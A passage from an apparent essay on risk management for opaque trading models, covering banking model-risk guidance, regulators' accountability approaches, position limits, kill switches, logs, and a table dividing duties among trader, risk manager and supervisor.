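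Nagel's comparison with a simple momentum rule shows how benchmarking can expose what a model is doing. But the comparison worked because Nagel already suspected momentum. If a bank compares one black box with another and gets similar results, it may learn only that both rely on the same pattern.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a neural network that forecasts returns, but not a language-model agent that reads the news and places trades. Banks have to rely on their general risk controls for the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.

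SR 26-2 also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory, so it probably would not cover an order router like Knight's, even at a bank.

The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, and that it drops the old detail on testing value at risk, checking computer code and analysing cases where staff override a model. The guidance also places less emphasis on separating the people who check a model from those who build it. That change is risky for trading models, because traders whose bonuses depend on a model have little reason to look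 for an unflattering explanation of its profits.

SR 26-2 addresses the problem of August 2007 by advising banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. But a bank can do this only for its own models, so a regulator still has to compare models across banks.

In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, recognises that existing explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that strict explainability requirements could keep banks from using better models. It suggests allowing some complex models with extra safeguards. Where a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could restrict its use to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum capital requirement that applies regardless of the model's results.

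The Bank of England puts more weight on responsibility. In its principles for model risk, in force since May 2024, it treats poor explainability as one source of a model's complexity and expects a named senior manager to answer for each bank's model risk framework. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body, considered overall accountability more important than having a person involved in each decision. This makes sense for trading, because nobody can review thousands of orders a second, and a person who approves them without reviewing them adds no protection.

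Accountability gives managers a reason to ask questions about a model, but it does not ensure that anyone can answer them. When nobody can, the Financial Stability Institute's approach is more useful because it limits how much can depend on the model. However, all of this guidance is for banks, and the losses in August 2007 centred on hedge funds.

### Limits, kill switches and logs

A firm can also control a model without understanding it. A position limit caps how much the model can hold, a kill switch stops it from trading, and a log records what it did.

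Position limits are the best protection against a fault that nobody foresaw. Knight acquired its unwanted positions at an average of nearly $150 million a minute. If the pace had been steady, an automatic limit of $500 million would have stopped the trading in under four minutes, whatever the cause. The limit has to run in separate software so that a fault in the trading program cannot disable it.

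Limits on losses can backfire when many firms have them. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, each with $5 of shares for every $1 of its own money, and each has to sell after losing 5% of its own money. One fund sells for an unrelated reason, and the price falls by 1%. The other nine each lose 5% of their own money and have to sell, which causes a crash even though every fund followed a sensible rule. Only someone who can see all ten portfolios could notice the danger beforehand.

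Kill switches have a similar weakness. In the flash crash, many firms' automatic systems stopped trading when prices moved sharply, which protected those firms but left fewer buyers in the market. Pausing the whole market worked better. The futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. A firm that stops a program still owns whatever the program bought, so it needs a plan for selling it.

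A kill switch is also hard to use when a model's performance decays slowly. Someone has to decide when a run of losses is more than bad luck, and it may take years of returns to tell. A firm that knows the source of a model's profits can decide in advance what would count as evidence that the source has gone, such as a change in how one month's returns relate to the next month's.

Logs let investigators reconstruct events, but a list of orders does not show why a machine-learning program placed them, so the firm also has to keep a copy of the program that investigators can rerun.

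These controls are cheaper than understanding a model, and a firm should have them even for a model it fully understands. They limit the damage from a sudden fault but are much weaker against crowded positions, fading patterns and programs that have stopped competing with each other. Those risks make it worth paying someone to find out what the model does.

### A specification for trader, risk manager and supervisor

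| | Trader | Risk manager | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of profit | States in writing why the model should make money, who is on the other side and what would show that the pattern has gone | Compares the model with simple rules, and tests it on data where the claimed pattern is absent | Reviews the claims for the largest models and looks for the same one at several firms |
| Track record | Reports how many strategies the team tried, with the years of data and the t-statistic | Repeats the test on later data that the trader has not used | Does not accept a few good years as proof |
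| Size | Trades within the limits | Sets limits in separate software and rehearses a breach | Adds up positions and borrowing across firms, including hedge funds where it has the power |
| Stopping | Agrees the conditions in advance | Can stop the model without the trader's consent, and has a plan for the remaining positions | Makes sure that exchanges can pause trading |
| Records | Keeps each version with its inputs and settings | Checks which version is running on every machine | Can obtain orders with matching clocks, and copies of learning programs to rerun |

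It makes more sense to let the amount at stake depend on how well the risk manager can explain a model's profits than to require an interpretable model for every trade. Many strategies are small, and a firm can afford to be wrong about them. If the explanation passes the tests, the model can have a normal share of the firm's capital. If nobody can explain the profits, the firm can still run the model with an amount it could lose entirely, provided that the model uses no borrowed money and its positions do not add to bets the firm already has.
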